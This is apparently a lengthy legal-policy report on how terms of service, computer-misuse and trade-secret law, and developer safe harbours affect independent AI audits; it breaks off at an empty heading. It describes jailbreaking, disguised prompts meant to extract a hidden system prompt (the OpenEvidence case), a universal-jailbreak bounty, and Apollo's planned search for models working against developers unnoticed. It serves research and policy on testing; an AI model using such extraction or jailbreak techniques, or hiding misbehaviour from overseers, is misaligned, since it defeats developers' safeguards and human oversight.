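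OpenAI's API agreement forbids each party from using the other's name on websites or in the media without written permission. The clause, headed "No Publicity", is probably aimed at marketing, but taken literally it would stop a university from naming the company whose model it tested. OpenAI seems unlikely to read the clause that way, because its publication policy has encouraged research on the API.

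The Act has large gaps for researchers. It protects an "individual" who is a party to the contract, so a university that holds the account in its own name may not be covered. Companies may still forbid the disclosure of trade secrets and confidential business information, which could include a system prompt. The Act also protects publication but not testing, so a developer could still object to how the team obtained its results. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce the Act, which gives researchers no right to sue for damages.

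A California statute forbids businesses to penalise consumers for statements about goods or services, and lets consumers sue for a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for a first violation. Someone whose personal account was closed after they published a critical review could argue that the closure was a penalty for the review. The developer would reply that it closed the account because the user had jailbroken the model. The statute covers only consumer contracts, so a laboratory with a business account probably couldn't use it.

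In 2003, a New York court ordered Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, to stop using a clause that barred publishing reviews or test results without the company's consent. The court found the wording deceptive. Even a clause that no court would enforce can deter people who don't know it is unenforceable. Newman and Sawicki therefore recommend voiding some one-sided terms and penalising companies that use too many of them.

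### The team's classifier

OpenAI's May 2025 API agreement forbids customers from using outputs to develop competing AI models, but makes an exception for models that mainly "categorize, classify, or organize data". The hypothetical team's harm-scoring classifier qualifies as long as the team doesn't distribute it. This lets the team calculate and publish its scores, but other researchers may want the classifier itself to check them.

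If the team shares the classifier, it loses the exception and has to consider whether the classifier competes with OpenAI's products. A program that only scores text for harm is no substitute for ChatGPT, but a free one could replace the tool OpenAI offers developers for checking text for harmful content. The team would be safer publishing its scoring instructions and the human ratings it used, so that others could build their own classifier.

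Anthropic's rules are harder to interpret. The consumer terms forbid using the service to develop competing products, "including to develop or train" any AI model. That could cover only models that compete, or it could count all training as competition. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, which cover the API, refer more narrowly to "competing AI models". The full clause, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, allows exceptions with Anthropic's express approval and forbids helping others do what it bans. The company's usage policy goes further and requires authorisation to train any AI model on its models' inputs and outputs, so a cautious team would ask first.

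A developer might struggle to enforce any of these bans. A ban on training with outputs restricts the use of text that nobody owns, so it is a good candidate for preemption under *ML Genius* and *Bright Data*. Henderson and Lemley think that terms against competition are more vulnerable than terms against harmful uses, partly because antitrust law may also invalidate them. The developer could still close the team's account.

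### Accusations of distillation

Developers wrote the training bans mainly to stop rivals from distilling their models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek was accused of "IP theft" because outputs of its R1 model resembled those of OpenAI's o1. Henderson and Lemley report that Melissa Holyoak, then a member of the FTC, said DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on outputs in violation of OpenAI's policies. Unlike an accusation of IP theft, a claim of unfair competition does not require OpenAI to have owned rights in the outputs, which is doubtful under US copyright law.

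In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 670 per account. The invented team sent 20,000 prompts from one account, so a developer that looked only at volume would find the team far more suspicious than a typical account in those campaigns. Anthropic also announced stricter checks on accounts for education and security research, because people had often set up fraudulent accounts through these routes, which honest researchers also use.

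Congress could ban distillation by statute, since preemption limits only state law. The effect on safety research would depend on how Congress defined the offence. A law against copying a model's abilities to build a rival would not affect most audits. A law against using outputs in breach of a developer's terms could make the team's classifier illegal, unless it exempted research.

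## When does testing become computer misuse or the taking of a trade secret?

In the United States, an auditor who sends prompts through her own account is probably not committing computer misuse, even if some of those prompts get past the model's refusals. Her legal risk is much greater if the developer tells her to stop and she returns under a new account. Trade secret law hardly affects ordinary answers, but it may protect a hidden system prompt or reasoning trace. The consequences can be more serious than in a dispute over terms of service, because computer misuse and trade secret theft can both be crimes.

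### The gates test

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2021). The computer's owner can also sue, but must usually show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

For decades, courts disagreed about whether people who had permission to use a computer exceeded their authorised access when they broke a rule about how to use it. If they did, a company could make almost any use of its computers a federal crime by banning it in its terms of service.

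The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. His login gave him access to the database, but his department allowed him to use it only for police work. The Court held, six to three, that he had not violated the CFAA, because a person exceeds authorised access only by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so his motive did not matter. Justice Barrett called this test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", in a passage quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*.

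This helps auditors because usage policies mostly list forbidden purposes. A customer who asks about self-harm in breach of such a policy is in much the same position as Van Buren. But the Court expressly left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contractual limits do too, and Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out that the opinion doesn't explain how a wrongdoer must get past a gate.

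In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms forbade. They sued the government because they feared prosecution. Judge John Bates, of the federal trial court in Washington, decided that breaking those terms would not violate the CFAA, and he dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution. He worried that a different ruling would let any website make conduct a crime by forbidding it in its terms. Someone testing a chatbot for bias with invented job applicants could likewise argue that breaking the provider's terms does not violate the CFAA.

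The company hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs, and LinkedIn sent it a letter demanding that it stop. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit concluded that the CFAA probably doesn't apply to pages anyone can read without logging in. On that reasoning, LinkedIn's letter could not withdraw permission, because nobody needed permission to read the pages. The trial judge later found, however, that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and in December 2022 hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

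### Does a jailbreak pass a gate?

Most auditors can't rely on *hiQ* directly, because developers usually require an account for API access. But a customer who logs in with that account has permission to send prompts. It is harder to say whether a model's refusal to answer a prompt counts as a further barrier to access.

Prompting a model for ordinary answers probably isn't computer misuse. Under Van Buren, the test is whether someone entered a part of the computer that was off limits. A model composes an answer about self-harm in response to the prompt, using the same software it uses for a recipe, rather than retrieving it from a closed folder.

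A gambling case, *United States v. Kane*, supports this view. Prosecutors charged two men who had won several hundred thousand dollars by exploiting a bug in video poker machines. A federal court in Nevada found that the men had not exceeded their authorised access. They had pressed buttons that any player could press, but in an order that had an effect the manufacturer had not foreseen. Jailbreaking is similar in that it involves typing words that any customer could type.

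Developers can cite an older case in reply. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet by exploiting flaws in ordinary software, including an email program. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction in 1991, partly because he had used that software in ways unrelated to its intended function. A developer could say the same of a jailbreak. But Morris's program also reached computers on which he had no account, whereas a jailbreaker stays within a conversation she is entitled to have. I expect most courts would find that difference decisive.

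A hidden system prompt is a closer case, because it exists before the user asks for it and the developer intends to keep it hidden. The developer could argue that the prompt is an off-limits area and that the model's refusal to reveal it is the gate. The auditor could answer that the developer's software sends the system prompt to the model with every message, so she only questioned a program about text it had already received. No court appears to have decided between these arguments. Henderson and Lemley expect the CFAA to give developers only limited help in enforcing their terms.

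The answer changes when a model can take actions. If a tester uses a prompt to get an AI agent to open another customer's files, she has obtained information from a part of the system she has no right to access, and it should not matter that she used a prompt rather than a stolen password.

### After the developer withdraws permission

A developer can revoke permission it has given. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power let people manage several social networks from one website, using their Facebook logins with their consent. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's IP address, but Power kept accessing the site from other addresses. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking Facebook's terms did not by itself violate the CFAA, but that Power's access after the letter was unlawful because Power knew it no longer had permission. Facebook met the $5,000 threshold with the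 cost of staff time spent investigating and responding.

Suppose the hypothetical team opens a second account after the developer closes its first. Under *Sandvig*, giving a false name on the form would not make this a crime. The Register of Copyrights also thought that opening a new account was probably not circumvention under section 1201, but that opinion does not settle what counts as authorisation under the CFAA. Much depends on whether the developer closed only the account or barred the team itself. An automatic notice that an account has closed may not bar the people behind it, especially if the service still accepts new customers. A lawyer's letter barring the team from the service is much closer to *Power Ventures*.

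A researcher whose access the developer has revoked by letter would not solve the problem by borrowing a colleague's account. The Ninth Circuit warned in *Power Ventures* that someone who has lost permission cannot regain it by enlisting a third party. In *United States v. Nosal*, also decided in 2016, it upheld the conviction of a former employee whose associates had used a current employee's password after the company revoked their own. A different university that repeats the study on its own initiative and through its own account is in a better position, since the developer has not revoked that university's permission.

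State laws add some risk. California's computer crime statute covers people who knowingly access a computer and take, copy or use its data without permission. The Ninth Circuit has held that the statute can apply even when the access itself was authorised, so a developer might try to use it against a customer with a valid login.

### What federal prosecutors have promised

In May 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Its definition of such research closely follows the section 1201 exemption for work on security flaws, but does not require the computer operator's permission, so it is far more useful to someone testing a commercial chatbot.

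The policy doesn't protect people who act in bad faith. Someone who finds a flaw and uses it to extort money from the company can't escape charges by calling the work research. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the Act, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they want to proceed against its advice.

The department's definition fits some AI research badly. A way to extract other users' conversations is a security flaw. If a chatbot gives worse career advice to women, it has a defect, but few people would call that a vulnerability. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that existing protections may therefore not cover research into discrimination, toxicity, inaccuracy and similar problems. The invented team's self-harm study is somewhere in between, because it concerns users' safety and tests whether people can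 defeat a safeguard.

Another part of the policy partly fills this gap. Prosecutors are not to bring charges merely because someone broke an access restriction in terms of service, and one of the department's examples is creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites. A bias auditor can rely on that instruction without showing that bias is a security flaw. According to Insurance Journal (2022), officials said that the *Sandvig* ruling had influenced the policy. But the policy treats people as unauthorised once they have received and understood a clear written order to stay out, so a researcher who ignores such an order in a lawyer's letter has much less protection.

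The Center reported in 2024 that the Department of Justice was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws. The department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy was still in its manual for prosecutors in May 2026, but the department does not appear to have announced a version that covers bias or harmful content. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so state prosecutors can still bring charges under their own laws, and companies can still sue.

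### The British offence

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. The maximum sentence for this basic offence is two years in prison. The Act creates no right to sue for damages, so a developer would have to either persuade the authorities to prosecute or bring a private prosecution itself.

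British courts have considered facts very like Van Buren's. In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), the High Court held that two police officers had not committed the offence when they obtained details about cars from the police national computer for private reasons. Two years later, in a case about an American Express employee, the House of Lords criticised some of that reasoning and held that permission to look at some data does not cover other data of the same type.

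Under the Act, authorisation depends on whether someone entitled to control access consented to access "of the kind in question". A prosecutor could argue that a developer consents to ordinary conversation but not to attempts to obtain its system prompt, particularly if the customer has accepted a term forbidding such attempts. The offence doesn't require success, so an auditor in Leeds who tries and fails to obtain a system prompt could still commit it if her access was unauthorised and she knew that.

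The Act has no general defence for research in the public interest. Security companies have campaigned for one for years, and the government began a review in 2021. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. A defence limited to vulnerabilities would leave out much research on bias and harmful content, as the American policy does.

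### What makes information a trade secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in US federal court, and nearly every state has a similar law. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because other people don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. A restaurant's unpublished sauce recipe can qualify, unlike the menu it shows customers.

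The owner must then show misappropriation, which means acquiring the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent in certain circumstances. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and electronic espionage. The Act expressly excludes reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it) from improper means, so a rival may buy a jar of the sauce and analyse it in a laboratory.

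The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 similarly lets people observe, study and test a product that is available to the public. It also protects people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing in the general public interest. American law protects such disclosures more narrowly.

### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

One American lawsuit raised nearly all of these questions about prompts. OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company, runs a chatbot that uses medical research to answer doctors' questions. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, and Pathway's chief medical officer.

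OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleged that the officer registered in September 2024 using a Florida practitioner's professional identification number. The public could ask the chatbot two questions a week, while verified health professionals had unlimited use of a more powerful version. In November, according to the complaint, he sent dozens of prompts meant to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, some disguised as medical questions. OpenEvidence sent a letter in December demanding that Pathway stop, and alleged that Pathway then tried to gain access again.

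The company claimed misappropriation of trade secrets, computer misuse, circumvention under section 1201, breach of contract and unfair competition. It accepted that companies may test competitors' chatbots, comparing this to a drinks company tasting a rival's soda. In its view, trying to obtain the system prompt was more like sneaking into the rival's premises for the recipe. That distinction would protect most safety audits, which study a model's ordinary answers.

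Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) described the same events as a single 15-minute chat that produced nothing. According to Pathway, the chatbot replied in varying words that the question was outside its scope. Pathway said its officer had registered under his real name and had no American identification number because he was a Canadian doctor. It also accused OpenEvidence's staff of using invalid numbers to test Pathway's product.

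Pathway argued that an unsuccessful attempt to obtain a trade secret is not misappropriation. OpenEvidence had alleged "on information and belief" that Pathway obtained at least part of the system prompt, but gave no example of a reply containing any of it. The federal Act allows a court to forbid threatened misappropriation, which may be why the complaint referred to secrets that Pathway had "acquired or threatened to acquire". Pathway also objected that OpenEvidence had called its system prompt a "crown jewel" without describing what was in it, even in a sealed filing. A developer bringing such a claim must describe its secret to the judge in enough detail to show how it differs from what is generally known.

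On computer misuse, Pathway relied on *hiQ* and argued that the website was open to the public. This was one of its weaker arguments, because OpenEvidence reserved the full version for registered professionals. The allegedly false identification number looks more like a way around an access restriction than any of the prompts do. An auditor who claims a medical licence to test a doctors' chatbot would run the same risk, but the invented team would not, because it used its own account. OpenEvidence put its costs of investigating and blocking the accounts at well over $5,000. Pathway cited a passage in *Van Buren* about technological harm and replied that such costs didn't count because nobody had damaged the system.

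The judge never ruled on these arguments. Doximity, an American company that OpenEvidence had sued separately in June 2025, announced that summer that it was buying Pathway. In October, OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway case but kept the right to refile its claims and planned to pursue them in the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Doximity had asked the judge in September to dismiss that case, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* lists what a competitor can "readily ascertain" from a chatbot by proper means as one of the unanswered questions.

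### Answers, system prompts and reasoning traces

A model's ordinary answers are unlikely to qualify as trade secrets. The developer sells them to anyone with an account, generally without asking customers to keep them confidential, and an answer that thousands of people can get by asking is not secret. The hypothetical team can publish its 170 ordinary transcripts without much concern about trade secret law.

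The law is less certain about very large collections of outputs. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the defendants had used a program to collect more than 43 million life insurance quotes from a free public website. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states, held that taking so many quotes could be misappropriation even though each one was public, because together they could reveal much of the secret database behind them. A company that collects millions of answers to copy a model's abilities might face a similar claim. The team's 20,000 answers about self-harm would not let anyone rebuild the model, and the model's refusal rate reveals even less about it.

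System prompts vary more in whether they qualify as trade secrets. A developer that publishes its prompts can't claim they are secret, and Pathway pointed out that Anthropic publishes system prompts for Claude. A company whose system prompt has circulated online for months would also struggle to claim secrecy. A few lines telling a chatbot to be polite have little economic value, whereas detailed instructions that took a company years to refine might have a lot. Training the model not to reveal the prompt and limiting which employees can see it would both help show that the company took reasonable measures to keep it secret.

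The developer would still have to prove improper means. An auditor can argue that questioning a product is reverse engineering, which is not by itself improper. Many terms of service forbid reverse engineering, but a federal judge in California held in *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012) that breaking such a term did not make reverse engineering an improper means under the state's trade secret law. A developer might instead call a disguised prompt a misrepresentation. That argument is untested, since the law of misrepresentation developed around deceiving people, and a disguised prompt deceives only a program. False details on a registration form are closer to misrepresentation, because the company relies on them when it opens the account.

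It also matters how hard it is to extract the system prompt. If one plain question is enough, anyone could readily discover the prompt, and the developer has no secret to protect. If it takes hundreds of attempts, the developer has a stronger claim, and the auditor has a harder time arguing that she merely used the product. The team should therefore keep a record of how it obtained the six transcripts that contain the system prompt. Redacting that text before publication would also reduce the risk considerably, because publishing a secret can permanently destroy its value.

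Reasoning traces raise a different difficulty, because the model writes a new one for every prompt. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full traces, which suggests that it values their secrecy. Rivals could train their own models on a large collection of traces. A single trace about a self-harm question has little value to them, though a developer might argue that it reveals a method common to all the traces. Summaries that the developer shows to users are not secret, and neither are full traces that a model displays.

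An auditor checking whether a model's stated reasons match its hidden reasoning may need the full reasoning trace. If she can get it only by bypassing the developer's protections, she takes on much the same legal risk as she would by extracting a system prompt. An agreement with the developer would be safer, but it would probably give the developer some say over what she publishes.

### OpenAI's accusation against The New York Times

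A company can accuse someone of hacking its products without bringing a computer misuse claim. In December 2023, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. In February 2024, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products. It alleged that the person needed tens of thousands of attempts and used deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use. The newspaper's lawyers answered that they had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

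OpenAI made the hacking accusation in a motion to dismiss parts of the newspaper's case, to suggest that ordinary users would never see such outputs. It did not bring a computer misuse claim against the newspaper, so the court did not have to decide whether the newspaper's prompts were hacking. Under *Van Buren*, the number of attempts alone would not have made them hacking. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to proceed, including a claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users.

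## What protection and access do developers grant by choice?

Developers have promised some researchers not to sue them, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few chosen organisations examine their internal systems. Other researchers get much less. Researchers have asked developers not to sue them and to keep their accounts open during tests, but no leading developer appears to have promised both to the public.

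Such promises can change a researcher's legal position, because the developer's consent would defeat most of its possible claims, whether for computer misuse, circumvention or breach of contract. A developer could therefore remove most of the invented team's legal risk by publishing a short statement of consent on its website.

### The promises researchers asked for

Longpre and colleagues drafted terms for a legal safe harbour in March 2024, in the paper behind the open letter calling for one. A company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who did good-faith research within its rules, and to make no claim over circumvention. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws, and would waive, for that research only, any terms of service that forbade it. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the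 research had been in good faith.

Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would restore any it had wrongly restricted. It would also arrange prompt, independent reviews of research proposals, offer an open appeals process, and not limit research merely because the results might harm its interests.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had listed and avoid disrupting the service or looking at other people's data. They would also have to report flaws promptly, then keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Within those limits, they could study any behaviour that the usage policy forbids, including the answers about self-harm that the hypothetical team wanted.

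The hardest question is who decides whether research was done in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research in 2024, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision. A company with such discretion could withdraw protection from a researcher whose results embarrassed it. Longpre and colleagues therefore consider the most important condition of a legal safe harbour to be that the company does not make the final decision. A court could review the researcher's conduct afterwards, and anyone who had broken the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose protection.

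That works for lawsuits, which come after the event, but a company has to decide whether to close an account while the prompts are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers in advance. This would help a doctoral student more than a freelance journalist, who may have no institution to vouch for her.

A company also can't promise immunity from prosecution. Its written permission would help a researcher charged with computer misuse, because lack of authorisation is part of the offence. But producing certain images is a crime in some countries even with the developer's permission. Longpre and colleagues want governments to provide separate protection for researchers who test whether models will produce them.

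### Which developers responded

After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour, which had covered security flaws, to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed this but thought the scope remained unclear. The word "academic", for example, might exclude a journalist or a campaigning charity that ran the same test as a university.

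The Canadian developer Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if the tester disclosed vulnerabilities appropriately. But it made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University that published the call for safe harbours. The protections Google, Meta and Anthropic offered at the time covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account, but not harmful or biased answers.

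Promises about accounts were even rarer. Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven companies and found an appeals process for enforcement decisions only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Anthropic has since added one.

The companies' terms of service do not yet reflect even these limited promises, and those for individual ChatGPT and Claude users had no research exception at the start of 2026. A researcher who relied on a safe harbour would have to argue that a policy on the company's website overrides its contract with her. That argument is reasonable, since American courts sometimes enforce a promise that a person has sensibly relied on, but a single sentence in the terms would make it unnecessary.

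### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

A safe harbour that requires researchers to report flaws is of little use if nobody at the company handles the reports. Many of the same researchers took up this problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which makes three proposals for general-purpose AI systems.

Under these proposals, researchers would use a standard form that identified the system and its version, described the flaw and how to reproduce it, and estimated how serious and common it was. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accepted many kinds of flaw, not just security holes, and protected the people who reported them. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to everyone it concerned, because a prompt that defeats one developer's safeguards often works on a competitor's model too, and hundreds of other firms may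 have built products on either.

Software security has had arrangements like these for decades, but the usual 90 days of confidentiality suits a software bug better than a chatbot's bad advice. A company can normally fix a bug in that time, and publishing the details earlier would help criminals. If a chatbot stops recommending help to suicidal users after one refusal, publishing early would not help criminals and might protect some users. The findings could also become obsolete if the developer replaces the model before the 90 days end.

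### HackerOne's safe harbour

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a ready-made promise called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It supplements a similar 2022 document for research on ordinary software. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* describes four main elements.

A company that adopts the framework recognises good-faith AI research as authorised and agrees not to take legal action over it. This addresses the central question in a computer misuse claim, which is whether the access was authorised. It should also defeat a circumvention claim over a hidden system prompt.

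Under the framework, a company grants limited exemptions from terms of service that would otherwise forbid the research, such as a ban on bypassing safeguards. The exemption would make it harder for the company to justify closing an account for a breach, but the framework, as Help Net Security describes it, contains no promise to keep accounts open. A developer whose terms let it suspend anyone at any time could still do so.

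If a third party brings a claim over authorised research, the developer supports the researcher. The hypothetical team might need this support because four of its transcripts contain most of a song's lyrics. The developer could confirm that it had allowed the test, but it could not permit the team to print lyrics that belong to a music publisher.

The promise covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. If a hospital builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model and adopts the framework, it can authorise tests of its own software. But the test prompts also reach a model on OpenAI's computers, and the hospital cannot consent on OpenAI's behalf.

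HackerOne's customers can choose whether to adopt the framework, with or without the older one, so a researcher has to check each company's programme for the promise. Help Net Security did not name any company that had adopted the framework at launch.

### Credits and bounties

Developers also invite outsiders to apply for free use of their models. In 2025 OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 in API credits and reviewed applications every quarter, while Anthropic ran a similar scheme for work on AI safety and alignment. A grant of this size would pay for many short prompts, but the recipient would still have to follow the developer's terms.

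Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to improve applicants' chances, and that those without connections sometimes never received an answer. These were informal conversations among people already working in the field, so they don't establish how common the problem was. The technical safe harbour includes an independent and prompt review of applications to address this problem.

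Bounty programmes pay people for finding flaws, usually of a kind the company has chosen. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first "universal" jailbreak, a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten of OpenAI's biology test questions. Applicants needed OpenAI's approval and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 that year for jailbreaks of a new safeguard, through an invitation-only programme run with HackerOne. In October 2025 Google opened a separate bounty for AI products, which excluded jailbreaks and harmful content. Google asked users to report these through the products themselves.

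These programmes probably make the models safer, and they give participants permission that other testers lack. But a participant in OpenAI's biology programme could not publish an audit from it, because the nondisclosure agreement covered the transcripts and findings that an audit reports.

### Testing under a confidentiality agreement

Some evaluators negotiate individual agreements instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside assessment: independent evaluations of a model, reviews of OpenAI's own testing methods, and probing by experts in a subject such as biology. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, OpenAI said that evaluators could publish work on its deployed models without its approval, but needed approval to publish the results of red-teaming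 before a release.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, worked under the stricter rule in June 2026. OpenAI gave it API access to GPT-5.6 Sol before release, including the model's raw reasoning traces and a "railfree" version, neither of which ordinary customers get. In its note on independence, METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post.

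METR takes no payment for such work, although developers have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Not being paid removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies because it cannot test the next unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI gave deeper access to three outside investigators, two of them METR employees and the third a researcher from another non-profit. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and accept redactions.

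Mother Jones adds that OpenAI first allowed the investigators only two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing important details. Mother Jones concludes that the study was far from complete. It discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its account of the study's weaknesses comes from the investigators.

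The investigation still produced a public account of events that nobody could have studied by prompting ChatGPT. The investigators needed OpenAI's internal records, and OpenAI decided how long they could examine them. On 28 July, before the investigation came out, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents, including the questions they should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings.

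### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged in it to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and each company can choose its own auditor.

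Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work on these terms. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

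Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture from evaluators because they may also work for its competitors. The concern is real, since METR signed an agreement with OpenAI a month later. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when an assessment needs them. The six evaluators may not share their work even with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects.

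METR decides what to publish about risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic cannot veto its findings but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

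So far only METR has this level of access. Anthropic plans three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it might widen SecureBio's rights after this review. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture.

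Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, because the companies feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying assessments under these agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. The blogger thezvi reproduces much of the announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

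Apollo Research's arrangement with OpenAI has the most detailed published terms. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for evidence that models could work against their developers without anyone noticing. They will assess whether training encouraged such behaviour, whether demanding tests bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

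Apollo accepted an unusual rule that it cannot publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. The rule might prevent an evaluator from publishing office rumour as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from employees who criticise it, since a criticism is often hard to prove from documents.

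METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run, though OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader study. Transluce has six weeks to check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and both sides intend to follow this with a longer assessment in early 2027. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them, so its work is closer to consultancy than to an audit.

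| Agreement | What the evaluator may see | Access to the developer's staff | What the developer may withhold | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Customer data, privileged legal material, model architecture | METR, subject to redactions in narrow categories |
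| Anthropic and SecureBio | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Not reported | Material outside that narrow review | Anthropic, which must approve |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Employees OpenAI has approved | Material it holds back for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Apollo, subject to redactions and the rule on conversations |
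| OpenAI and METR | Models, records and monitoring data from one training run | Not reported | Material outside the agreed run | Not reported |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Material outside the agreed scope | Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not reported | Not reported | Goodfire plans to publish findings |

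Both developers chose which organisations to admit. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones.

### Is this employee-like access?

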